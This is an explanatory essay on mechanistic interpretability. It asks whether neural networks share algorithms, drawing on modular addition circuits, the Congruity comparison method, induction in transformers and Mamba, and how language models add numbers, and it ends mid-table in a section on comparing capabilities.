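A neuron can pick out a coset with a wave. On a dial of 12, a wave with three peaks has them at 0, 4 and 8, the multiples of 4. This doesn't work on a dial of 59, because 59 is prime and its numbers can't be split into cosets like this one. On a dial of 11, which is also prime, the three peaks fall at 0, 3⅔ and 7⅓. The wave's height is 1 at 0, 0.84 at 4 and 7, and 0.42 at 3 and 8, and it is negative at every other number. McCracken and colleagues call a set like 3, 7, 0, 4, 8 an *approximate coset*. Its members are neighbours if we go round the dial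 in steps of 4.

Combining several approximate cosets singles out the answer, which one alone only narrows down. If a network on a dial of 11 used only the three-peaked wave, the correct answer would have a logit of 1, and the highest logit among the wrong answers would be 0.84. Adding a wave with one peak would raise the correct answer's logit to 2 and lower the highest wrong one to 0.70.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for the correct logit to exceed the others by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least an even chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by a tenth of the number of frequencies. By their formula, 4 frequencies are enough for n = 59, and 8 for n = 5,900.

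Their experiments mostly agree with this account. They trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. In most settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with sine waves without losing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, the networks also learned frequencies that divide 66, which give exact cosets, disproportionately often. This result is the most specific support for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because we wouldn't expect it from the use of waves alone.

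McCracken and colleagues themselves report an exception to the logarithmic rule. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied a network of this type on addition modulo 23 and found all 11 frequencies among its 512 neurons. They describe the neurons as voting. Each vote favours the right answer but adds errors that depend on the neuron's phase, and these errors largely cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

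Even then, the Pizza's distance factor affects the output. He et al. calculate that such a network also produces a peak at double each input, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 3 + 8 on a dial of 23, the main peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 6 and 16. Their calculation uses neurons that square their input instead of applying the max(0, …) rule. They justify this by showing that the trained network still answers perfectly after the same substitution.

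### Wrong description or coarser description?

The case for one algorithm combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Zhong and colleagues misdescribed a network. If Model B averages its inputs, then calling it a Clock was a mistake that can be corrected without changing the level of detail they chose. The discs are evidence for this claim, which is well supported for most of what the first layer does but not yet for nearly opposite pairs.

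The other claim is that different procedures can follow one template. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. They accept that the same features "can be computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". The claim could be true even if Model B were a perfect Clock. Because the template is a coarser description, showing that it fits both networks doesn't show that they are alike in detail. The two papers share five authors, which may be why people treat the two claims as one.

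A template has to be more specific than the task, or every network that adds correctly would fit it. One test is whether a network could do the task without fitting the template. A network could store all 3,481 answers in a table, or it could add the numbers normally and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more. Neither method needs waves or circles, so the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem passes the test. The networks that arranged their numbers along a line might be real examples of a different algorithm.

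But most of the template's content comes from the waves. In the proof of their main theorem, McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies the template, so a network that uses waves must have approximate cosets. The template adds only the claims that the network uses few frequencies, which has a known exception, and that it tends to use exact cosets when they exist.

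Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose another template, in which all the networks approximate one map from a torus to a circle:

(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb) → (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

This is modular addition itself, written in coordinates on a circle. It fits any network that represents its inputs as points on a circle and ends with the right answer on a circle, whatever it does in between. In causal abstraction terms, the map drops every intermediate variable, so it specifies how the network encodes its inputs and outputs but not the procedure that connects them.

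Even the shared encoding may be mostly due to the task. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, ask why networks use circles. A well-known theory predicts that a network choosing among 97 answers will spread them over 96 dimensions to keep them as far apart as possible, but a circle uses only two. They calculate that the extra dimensions improve the network's score by only a limited amount, while the added penalty from *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights in training, grows with the number of answers. When weight decay is strong enough, the circle is the better solution overall. If this is right, we should expect circles in networks trained this way even if they combine their inputs differently, so finding circles in two networks is weak evidence that they share a procedure.

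The verdict then varies with the description:

| Description | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Encoding of numbers in the networks studied | Waves | Waves | Waves |
| First layer, for one frequency | Disc | Disc, with some a + b waves | Torus |
| Effect of distance on the correct logit | Usually strong | Varies from network to network | Weak |

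The row about the first layer seems the most useful for comparing algorithms, because it concerns an intermediate result and applies to every architecture. It divides the networks between two procedures, but differently from Zhong and colleagues. The attention networks mostly combine their inputs into one point before the neurons act, while networks with concatenated inputs keep them separate.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would object that a disc is a flattened torus, so all the networks use shapes from one family. That is true, but the flattening discards information. It sends the input pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) to the same point, so a network with one circle can't tell them apart. This difference affects how the networks perform the task, so it matters under Shapiro's test.

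### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs usually matters.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve both tasks by one general method, in which they represent each input as a matrix, multiply the matrices and read off the answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this method includes the Clock as a special case. In 2024 Stander and colleagues analysed networks they had trained on permutations under the same conditions, and found circuits based on cosets instead. Wu and colleagues have since worked towards a unified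 account.

Three cards, one of them an ace, can be reordered in six ways. The two reorderings that bring the ace to the top form a coset, and so do the two that bring it to the middle. If we know which cards end up on top and in the middle, we know the whole reordering, much as two remainders identify a number on a dial of 12.

McCracken and colleagues think that approximate cosets could unify modular addition and permutations, because exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that this extends to every task of this mathematical type, but acknowledge that they have not examined the many cases between these two. It is not yet clear how much the conjecture rules out. In modular addition, any wave gives an approximate coset, and if the definition is equally broad for other tasks, we would learn little from finding a shared template.

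Some of this dispute may also be about notation. On a dial of 12, we can write the coset 0, 4, 8 as a sum of waves:

¼ × (1 + 2 cos 90t + cos 180t)

With angles in degrees, this equals 1 when t is 0, 4 or 8 and 0 for every other number. A researcher who looks for waves and one who looks for cosets could therefore both describe the same circuit correctly in different terms. Whether that happened with the permutation networks depends on their actual weights, and interventions are a better way to find out than comparing the researchers' terms.

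### Differences below the level of the algorithm

Recent work has also found networks that use the wave-based method but carry it out differently. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 and found that their input weights were close to square waves, which jump between high and low values, rather than smooth waves. The phases still followed the usual rule that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

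The shape of the wave slightly affects performance. In Swaroop's hand-built networks with 256 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 98.5% accuracy and smooth ones gave 97.9%. With neurons that square their input, smooth waves did at least as well at every size. The two shapes seem more like versions of one algorithm than different algorithms, since every step has the same role in both. Someone studying why ReLU networks prefer square waves would still need to distinguish them.

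Some networks in the same study contained most of an algorithm and still failed at the task. Swaroop trained them on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong, and they got only 0.4% of new sums right. He then extracted the frequencies and phases from their weights and used them to build clean networks, with square waves for the input and smooth waves for the output. The clean networks got 95.8% right. We could say that the original networks had learned the algorithm, but we couldn't predict their answers from it.

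Sager and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed how the networks learned. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and added numbers modulo 31. One group learned by the standard method, another by a version that gives every neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of equal size, and a third from the signals of a feedback controller. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in all three groups, and it was above 0.97 under eight other *optimizers*, the rules that turn learning signals into changes in the weights. These values are too high for any of the networks to count as a Pizza by the 2023 criterion.

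They aren't necessarily Clocks either. The networks received concatenated inputs and had no attention, so the phase results would lead us to expect a torus and high distance irrelevance even without Clock-style multiplication. Sager and colleagues claim only that the networks share a computation based on waves, and their evidence is fairly good but incomplete. A formula made of waves in a + b − c explained 57% of the variance in the logits after standard training and 42% after training with equalized signals, but on its own it gave the right answer for every pair held out of training. The unexplained part varied considerably between starting points, so it probably isn't a second algorithm that all the networks share.

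The networks differed much more in how many neurons they used. By a measure based on the size of each neuron's output weights, networks with standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and networks with equalized training used about 254. The equalized networks were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The standard networks learned subtraction about twice as fast after learning addition, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. Knowing that both kinds of network add with waves would not have been enough to predict either result.

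## Comparing algorithms across language models and architectures

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can propose specific algorithms and argue over which one a network follows, but nobody knows what algorithms to propose for most of what a language model does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva therefore test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying what it is. If this works, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that is too difficult to analyze directly.

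### Congruity

Sun and Toneva call a description of a network's procedure an *interpretation*, and any network that fits the description an *implementation* of it. Two interpretations are equivalent, on their account, if they have the same implementations, so one network that implements only one of them shows that they aren't equivalent. For instance, the hand-built network for two relations implements the procedure that checks each pair but doesn't implement the chain that starts with the first and third inputs, so those two procedures aren't equivalent.

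Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva work with samples. Their method, *Congruity*, has four steps:

1. In each model, find components that make no difference to its answers on the task.
2. Disable or alter some of them. This produces a variant that should still run the same algorithm, because only irrelevant parts have changed.
3. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2, and run all three on the same inputs. Check whether the activations of model 1's variants are closer to each other than to those of model 2's variant.
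4. Do the same with the models' roles reversed, and repeat both checks many times.

Let a be the share of trials in which model 1's variants are closer to each other, and b the corresponding share for model 2. The score is

congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|

If nothing distinguishes the two models' variants, each check is a coin toss, so a and b are both ½ and the score is 1. If each model's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's, a and b are both 1 and the score is 0. If a and b are both 0.8, the score is 0.4.

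Sun and Toneva measure closeness by looking for the linear map that best turns one model's activations into the other's. They do this in both directions and use the larger error. They also limit how much the map may stretch the activations. Like the restriction to rotations in causal abstraction, this limit is a choice about which recodings to allow.

The formula can give two models a perfect score even when no variant of one is close to any variant of the other. Suppose model 1's variants are 1 unit apart, model 2's are 14 units apart, and every variant of one model is 10 units from every variant of the other. Then a is 1, b is 0 and the score is 1. Reporting a and b separately would reveal such cases.

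### Why the method still needs a level of description

If a description leaves out every intermediate step, any two models with the same outputs count as running the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove two less obvious results of this kind.

Any two circuits with the same outputs can be combined into a third that runs them side by side and averages their answers. Both original circuits are abstractions of the third, so finding one network that implements two procedures doesn't show that the procedures are the same.

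The other result concerns circuits that each contain at least one variable with no effect on the output. An invertible recoding can turn either circuit into the other by storing all the values that one computes in the other's unused variable. A single number can store several numbers because we can interleave their digits. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, from which we can recover both.

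Sun and Toneva conclude that if we don't fix a level of description, "the same algorithm" means only "the same function". In Congruity, researchers still fix the level, through their choice of variants. If they alter only a few idle attention heads, the variants are almost the same network, and the comparison is fine-grained. If the variants also differ in size and architecture, the comparison is coarser. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers made the variants in similar ways.

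Sun and Toneva also prove inequalities that relate interpretations to activations. They assume that the two models' outputs are close, that a small change to a circuit causes only a proportionally small change in activations, and that the activations reveal the parts of the circuit being compared. Roughly, the first inequality is

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of each one's implementations + distance between activations + error terms

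Comparing activations is informative when an interpretation is detailed, because its implementations are all much alike. Similar activations prove little about a coarse interpretation, which can be implemented in very different ways.

A second inequality is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations, but it does not establish this. Its lower bound on the distance between interpretations is the distance between activations minus error terms, and a lemma in the same paper proves that the error terms are always at least as large as the distance between activations. The bound is therefore never above zero, and the evidence that a low Congruity score indicates a different algorithm is mainly experimental.

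### Six ways to detect a permutation

In the first experiment, Sun and Toneva knew the right answer because they had written the algorithms themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures, four of which begin by sorting the list. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. Here is how three of the six handle lists of three numbers:

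| Procedure | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort from high to low, add 0, 1, 2 in order, and check that all results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate | Odd, even, odd: yes | Odd, even, even: no |
| Replace each number with how many others are smaller, and look for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

They translated each procedure into the weights of a transformer, then trained 100 more transformers for each procedure to follow the same steps. The trained transformers had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time.

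Models with the same procedure had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The measure therefore distinguishes six algorithms at a fine grain and two, sorting and counting, at a coarser one.

The sorting procedures may be less alike than the 0.43 suggests, because Sun and Toneva describe it as the average over a four-by-four square of comparisons, which would include comparing each procedure with itself. If those four scores were close to 1, different sorting procedures averaged only about 0.24, which is still far above 0.01.

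### Indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification in real language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences.

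Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. By this measure, Pythia-160M is equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times its size. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT2-medium and Pythia-410M with GPT2-small, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

They interpret the gap between families as a difference in algorithm, because earlier researchers had found different circuits. One of their sources is Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. But the Pythia circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe has most of the parts of the GPT-2 circuit:

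1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and raise the logit of "Mary".

The families differ in the role of *copy suppression heads*, which lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word is already in the text. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2, where they lower the logit of "Mary", and help in Pythia, where they lower the logit of "John".

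Most people would say these are two versions of one algorithm. A score of 0.13 seems low for such a small difference, given that procedures that share only a sorting step may average 0.24 or more. The circuit diagrams may leave out larger differences, or Congruity may also be sensitive to things other than the algorithm. The Pythia models share an architecture and training setup that GPT-2 doesn't have, which could make activations harder to match across families even where the steps are the same. Testing both families on a task where their circuits are known to match would help separate these explanations.

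The small number of sentences is another concern. Each layer of Pythia-160M has 768 activations per word, so an unrestricted linear map could nearly always match two models exactly on 200 sentences. The scores therefore depend heavily on the limit on stretching.

Middling scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 names parts of speech with how it predicts the next word in ordinary text, and the score was 0.48. The score was higher for full stops and closing brackets, which makes sense because they depend mostly on grammar. But two sorting procedures scored 0.43, and it would be odd to conclude that they are less alike than naming parts of speech and predicting the next word in general.

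Tigges and colleagues show the effect of grain more clearly, because they compared models with earlier versions of themselves. They followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept performing the task. The circuit changed if we describe it by individual heads, but not if we describe it by kinds of head.

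The coarser description is still incomplete. For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total effect came from the heads they had identified. The figure was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. Unidentified heads could account for much of the rest. They also found that Pythia-160M lacks a type of head that the larger models use to detect repeated words. If Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B run the same algorithm, it must be one described coarsely enough to leave out this difference.

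### Induction in transformers and Mamba

GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compares Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention heads. Mamba processes a text one token at a time and carries information forward in a *state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each step. Before each update, a *convolution* mixes the current token with the few before it.

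Mamba can nevertheless continue repeated patterns, as the induction circuit does in transformers. For "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", both should predict "sat":

| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link the two words | At "sat", a head records that the preceding word was "cat" | At "on", the convolution combines "cat" and "sat" |
| Store the link | In the activations at "sat" | Mainly in the state of layer 17 |
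| Use it at the second "cat" | A later head finds the record and copies "sat" | The model looks up "cat" in the state and raises the logit of "sat" |

Wang and colleagues found the Mamba circuit by patching. Changing the state of layer 17 lowered the logit of the correct word more than changing any other layer's state, and the important information entered that state one token after the word to be copied. Mamba could in principle have stored the link at "sat", and they don't know why this happens one token later. They saw the same delay in early work on indirect object identification.

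They conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. That is reasonable if the algorithm is to store pairs of neighbouring words, look up the current word and copy its partner, because the delay then changes only when one step happens. But the delay might affect behaviour in a text such as "cat sat cat", where Mamba would have to store the pair and look it up at the same token.

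How the models store the links could matter more. A transformer keeps separate activations for every earlier word, while Mamba stores all the links in one state, so we would expect Mamba to lose some links when a text contains enough different pairs. We can treat the models as running one algorithm when predicting the next word of a short text, but we should distinguish them when predicting how performance declines with length.

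The evidence is also less exact than the claim that the networks share an algorithm. Patching shows where information travels in Mamba, but Wang and colleagues did not write the algorithm as a causal model and test it on both networks with interchange interventions. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of how similar the circuits are.

Researchers compared features in Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures, using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it best over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore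 made little difference beyond that made by the random seed and the autoencoder.

This shows that the models respond to many of the same things, but two programs can use the same variables in different procedures. The best-matched features were also mostly very simple, such as a feature for a particular word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

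### Matching number features with different uses

Newer work shows that a match between architectures can disappear at a finer level of description. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for *periodic* features, which repeat at regular intervals, in how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A feature with period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and one with period 10 depends on the last digit.

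Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every system examined, including transformers, Mamba and simple word embeddings that predate large language models. They stood out even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A strong periodic pattern in two models is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the text already has the pattern.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several architectures, each with about 300 million weights, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance on both, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

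A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models represent each number by a single value:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Model Q | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both models, the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even numbers, so the period-2 pattern is equally strong. A cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even in Model P, but no single cut-off does so in Model Q, because the differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the group averages.

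So both models can have features with period 10 even if only one has the last digit in a form that a linear step can use. The LSTM might still recover the digit non-linearly, and embeddings are only the starting point of a computation. But matching periodic patterns are too coarse a comparison to show that the models share a method of arithmetic.

### How language models add

Researchers have given several accounts of how language models add ordinary numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for the number's size.

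To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced the activations for one of the numbers with the point that their formula predicts. This had 86% of the effect of patching in the real activations. They then traced the sum through the model. Attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the final position, middle MLP layers produce the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. They call this the Clock algorithm, and consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence that all three models use this algorithm.

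That evidence supports their account of how the calculation starts and ends better than it supports calling the algorithm a Clock. The Clock's distinctive step is multiplying the two numbers' coordinates, and small networks can add numbers represented on circles without that step. More than one procedure could therefore produce a helix for the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models in 2024. Nikankin and colleagues claim that the models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, in individual neurons. Since both teams examined the same models, differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

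*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) suggests that much of this dispute is about the level of description. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model works out what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the answer is 22. The period-5 neurons together indicate a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and the period-2 neurons indicate an even number. The neurons with longer periods help to distinguish 22 from 2, 12 and other even numbers with the same remainder.

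One of the period-5 neurons responds when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number added to it is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Described together with the rest of its group, this neuron is part of a general method for finding a remainder, though by itself it looks like a rule of thumb for a few cases.

This doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, because "no definite algorithm" is a claim about the whole collection of neurons. The claim is wrong if the neurons follow one rule across all inputs, but closer to the truth if they cover only some cases. In Llama, at least, the evidence favours a general method. Feucht and colleagues found that disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors involved two large numbers, possibly because the researchers had missed some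 neurons with long periods.

It is less clear whether Llama uses the Clock. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums, which GPT-J's neurons can't do. For questions about times and dates, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum from each number, much as the Clock requires. For ordinary addition, both sums depend on both numbers. Multiplying them still produces a product of the numbers' waves, along with other terms. Llama and GPT-J may therefore follow the same steps from two helices to a third but carry them out with different operations.

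In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a different division of work, in which MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, using Fourier features with long periods, and attention layers mainly compute exact properties, such as whether the answer is odd or even. For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 95 and a last digit of 5 are enough to give the answer.

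Zhou and colleagues' account of addition in GPT-2 matches the accounts of GPT-J and Llama in combining long periods with short ones, but conflicts with them over which components do what. In GPT-J the attention heads mostly move numbers around, and in Llama some of the 28 MLP neurons handle odd and even. Kantamneni and Tegmark note, however, that Zhou and colleagues analysed a version of GPT-2 with further training, so each account may be correct about its own model. If so, the models use the same general method for adding, but different components carry out its parts.

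Zhou and colleagues also found a difference that remains at this coarser level of description. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the long periods and were less accurate. They only estimated the sum, which is a different procedure from estimating it and also checking the last digit. Giving a new model the number embeddings of a pre-trained one restored its performance.

Some findings may seem to conflict because researchers assume that a model has just one method. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's output usually comes from several mechanisms working in parallel, which can support, duplicate or override one another. Often several combinations of mechanisms are each sufficient for a task, and none is necessary. On this view, one team could find a helix and another heuristics because the model has both.

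The ablations in Llama limit how far this applies to addition, because one small group of neurons was nearly indispensable. Other mechanisms could still account for the 24% accuracy that remained. If Queloz and Beckmann are right in general, two models could share one mechanism but rely on it to different degrees. A comparison should then report how much each mechanism contributes in each model.

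### One mechanism for sums, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?", a question about addition modulo 12, by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The small networks do modular addition by moving around a circle, but Llama doesn't, even though language models represent the months in a circle. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and the periods of those neurons suit base 10 rather than the 12-month or 7-day cycle.

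They first used distributed alignment search to locate where the model combines its inputs, which was around layer 18 for all four tasks. A circular representation of the answer month became detectable only in layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it to do the addition.

They then moved activations between tasks. When they patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On month questions, this worked about as often as the model answers correctly without it. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting outputs that were 100 too high, such as 114, and the model never answered with a month.

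Swapping a value between two different tasks is a demanding test because Feucht and colleagues chose the coordinates separately for each task, so the search could not optimize for the effect of moving a value between tasks. The results would be surprising if the model's activations didn't contain a sum at that point. Their attempt to steer the answers by changing the periodic features directly was less impressive, because they had to make the features ten times their normal size.

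These algorithms differ more clearly than the Clock and the Pizza do. On a dial of 12, the Clock puts sums of 2 and 14 at the same point. Llama keeps them apart at layer 18, as shown by patching, which produces different numbers for questions with the same answer. The description "combine the waves of two numbers into waves of their sum" covers both methods, but it omits whether the task or the number system sets the circle's size.

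The intermediate sum also explains some of Llama's mistakes. Llama often gets questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions it had answered incorrectly into ordinary addition prompts, the model produced the right total (30 for the question above) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. They have not worked out how the conversion happens. They also tested only Llama, so another model with the same scores on these questions might be failing at a different step.

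## What comparisons of capability require

A *capability* is what a system can reliably do over a range of inputs, as opposed to its score on one test. People often want to know whether two models have the same capability, or which has more of it, even when their architectures differ. One view is that the answer depends only on how reliably each model succeeds. Another is that it depends partly on the algorithm each model runs. A third possible view is that how closely the models must match depends on what we want to infer from the comparison.

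### Reliable success

Recent definitions of capability in machine learning tend to refer only to behaviour. According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items, so a single failure doesn't show that a model lacks a capability.

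Harding and Sharadin work out a more careful version in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A single success proves little, because a program that ignores its input and picks words at random will occasionally give a right answer. Even reliable success can mislead, since someone who has memorized which vases in a test are Ming and which are forgeries will pass without being able to detect forgeries.

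They therefore propose a *conditional analysis*, on which a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By trying they mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output. One way to check whether a model is trying is to change the input. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces the symbols. A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

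Comparing two models under the same conditions can be unfair, since a prompt that works well for one may work badly for the other. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, and count only the answers where it was "trying". This excludes prompts that give away the answer.

The algorithm matters very little on this account. Harding and Sharadin say that someone who used a rule of thumb to judge every vase correctly would be able to detect forgeries. That seems right, and it means we can compare a transformer with a Mamba model, or with a person, before anyone knows how either works.

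It is hard to decide which inputs count. Harding and Sharadin base the choice on the setting in which people will use the model, which works if we know the setting. They also concede that behaviour doesn't always show what best explains an output, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. They still judge capability by success, but internal evidence can help researchers decide which successes count.

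### The algorithm as part of the capability

Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to consider more than how often a model succeeds. A doctor consults a model about a puzzling case, knowing that it scored 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. The score doesn't show whether the model relies on shortcuts that will fail here. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which she is trying to find out. Only something that persists from the old cases to the new one can justify her trust, so she needs to know about the process that produces the answers. Their argument concerns whether models understand things, but it also applies to capabilities if we attribute them in order to predict how models will perform on new cases.

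An experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, shows how much a near-perfect score can leave open. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner.

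Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. The counting and nesting rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which has two opening and two closing brackets that don't nest correctly. On such strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few accepted any of these strings that began with an opening bracket, although they didn't do this on strings like those in training. Models with two or three layers could learn either the counting or the nesting rule, depending partly on their random starting point, but no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

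It would be odd to say that all 270 models have the same capability, and we can explain why without mentioning algorithms. The models give different answers to some strings, so they differ in what they can do once the task includes those strings.

Requiring a shared algorithm would also exclude too much. Two people who add by different methods can both add. If small differences in method counted, hardly any two separately trained networks would share a capability, and if only large ones counted, we would need a reason for where we drew the line. Some models also use several mechanisms for one task, so there may be no single algorithm to compare. It seems better to treat the algorithm as evidence about how far a capability extends than as part of the capability.

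### Two models that score 95% at addition

Suppose two models, Column and Estimator, each get 95% of three-digit sums right. Column adds one column at a time and carries, as children learn to do. It writes the wrong digit in 1.7% of columns, at random, so it gets all three right with probability 0.983³, or 95%.

Estimator combines two heuristics. One gives the last two digits of the answer and is always right. The other estimates the total, and the model outputs the number closest to that estimate among those ending in the two digits. For 467 + 385, the last two digits are 52. An estimate of 870 leads to 852, which is correct, but an estimate of 910 leads to 952. Estimator is right whenever its estimate is within 50 of the true sum, which happens 95% of the time.

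To predict how Column and Estimator will perform on longer sums, we assume that Column treats extra columns exactly like the first three. We also assume that the errors in Estimator's estimates follow a bell curve and grow in proportion to the numbers, while Estimator's last two digits remain correct.

| Digits in each number | Column | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 93% | 16% |
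| 6 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 81% | Practically 0% |

A score of about 80% on twelve-digit sums would rule out Estimator's method. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, because a model that carries might still fail if it had learned to carry separately in each of three columns and had no procedure for a fourth. So "it carries digits" is too coarse a description for predicting twelve-digit performance. We also have to know whether the model uses the same procedure in every column.

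We could tell whether each model carries or estimates by checking the last digits of its wrong answers on three-digit sums. In 1,000 sums, each model should make about 50 mistakes. About 17 of Column's should have the wrong last digit, even if it can't go beyond three columns, while none of Estimator's should. Testing longer sums would show whether the carrying extends to new columns.

A shop that needs to add two prices between £1 and £9.99 could use either model if it cares only how often the total is right. If it cares about the size of the mistakes, it matters that when Estimator is wrong, it is off by at least £1, while Column is sometimes off by only a penny. Column is the better choice for adding twelve-digit numbers.

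### Matching the grain to the inference

Geiger, Harding and Icard judge an explanation partly by what it helps us predict. We can treat comparisons of capability in the same way, because different inferences require descriptions of different grain:

| What we want to infer | What has to match | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
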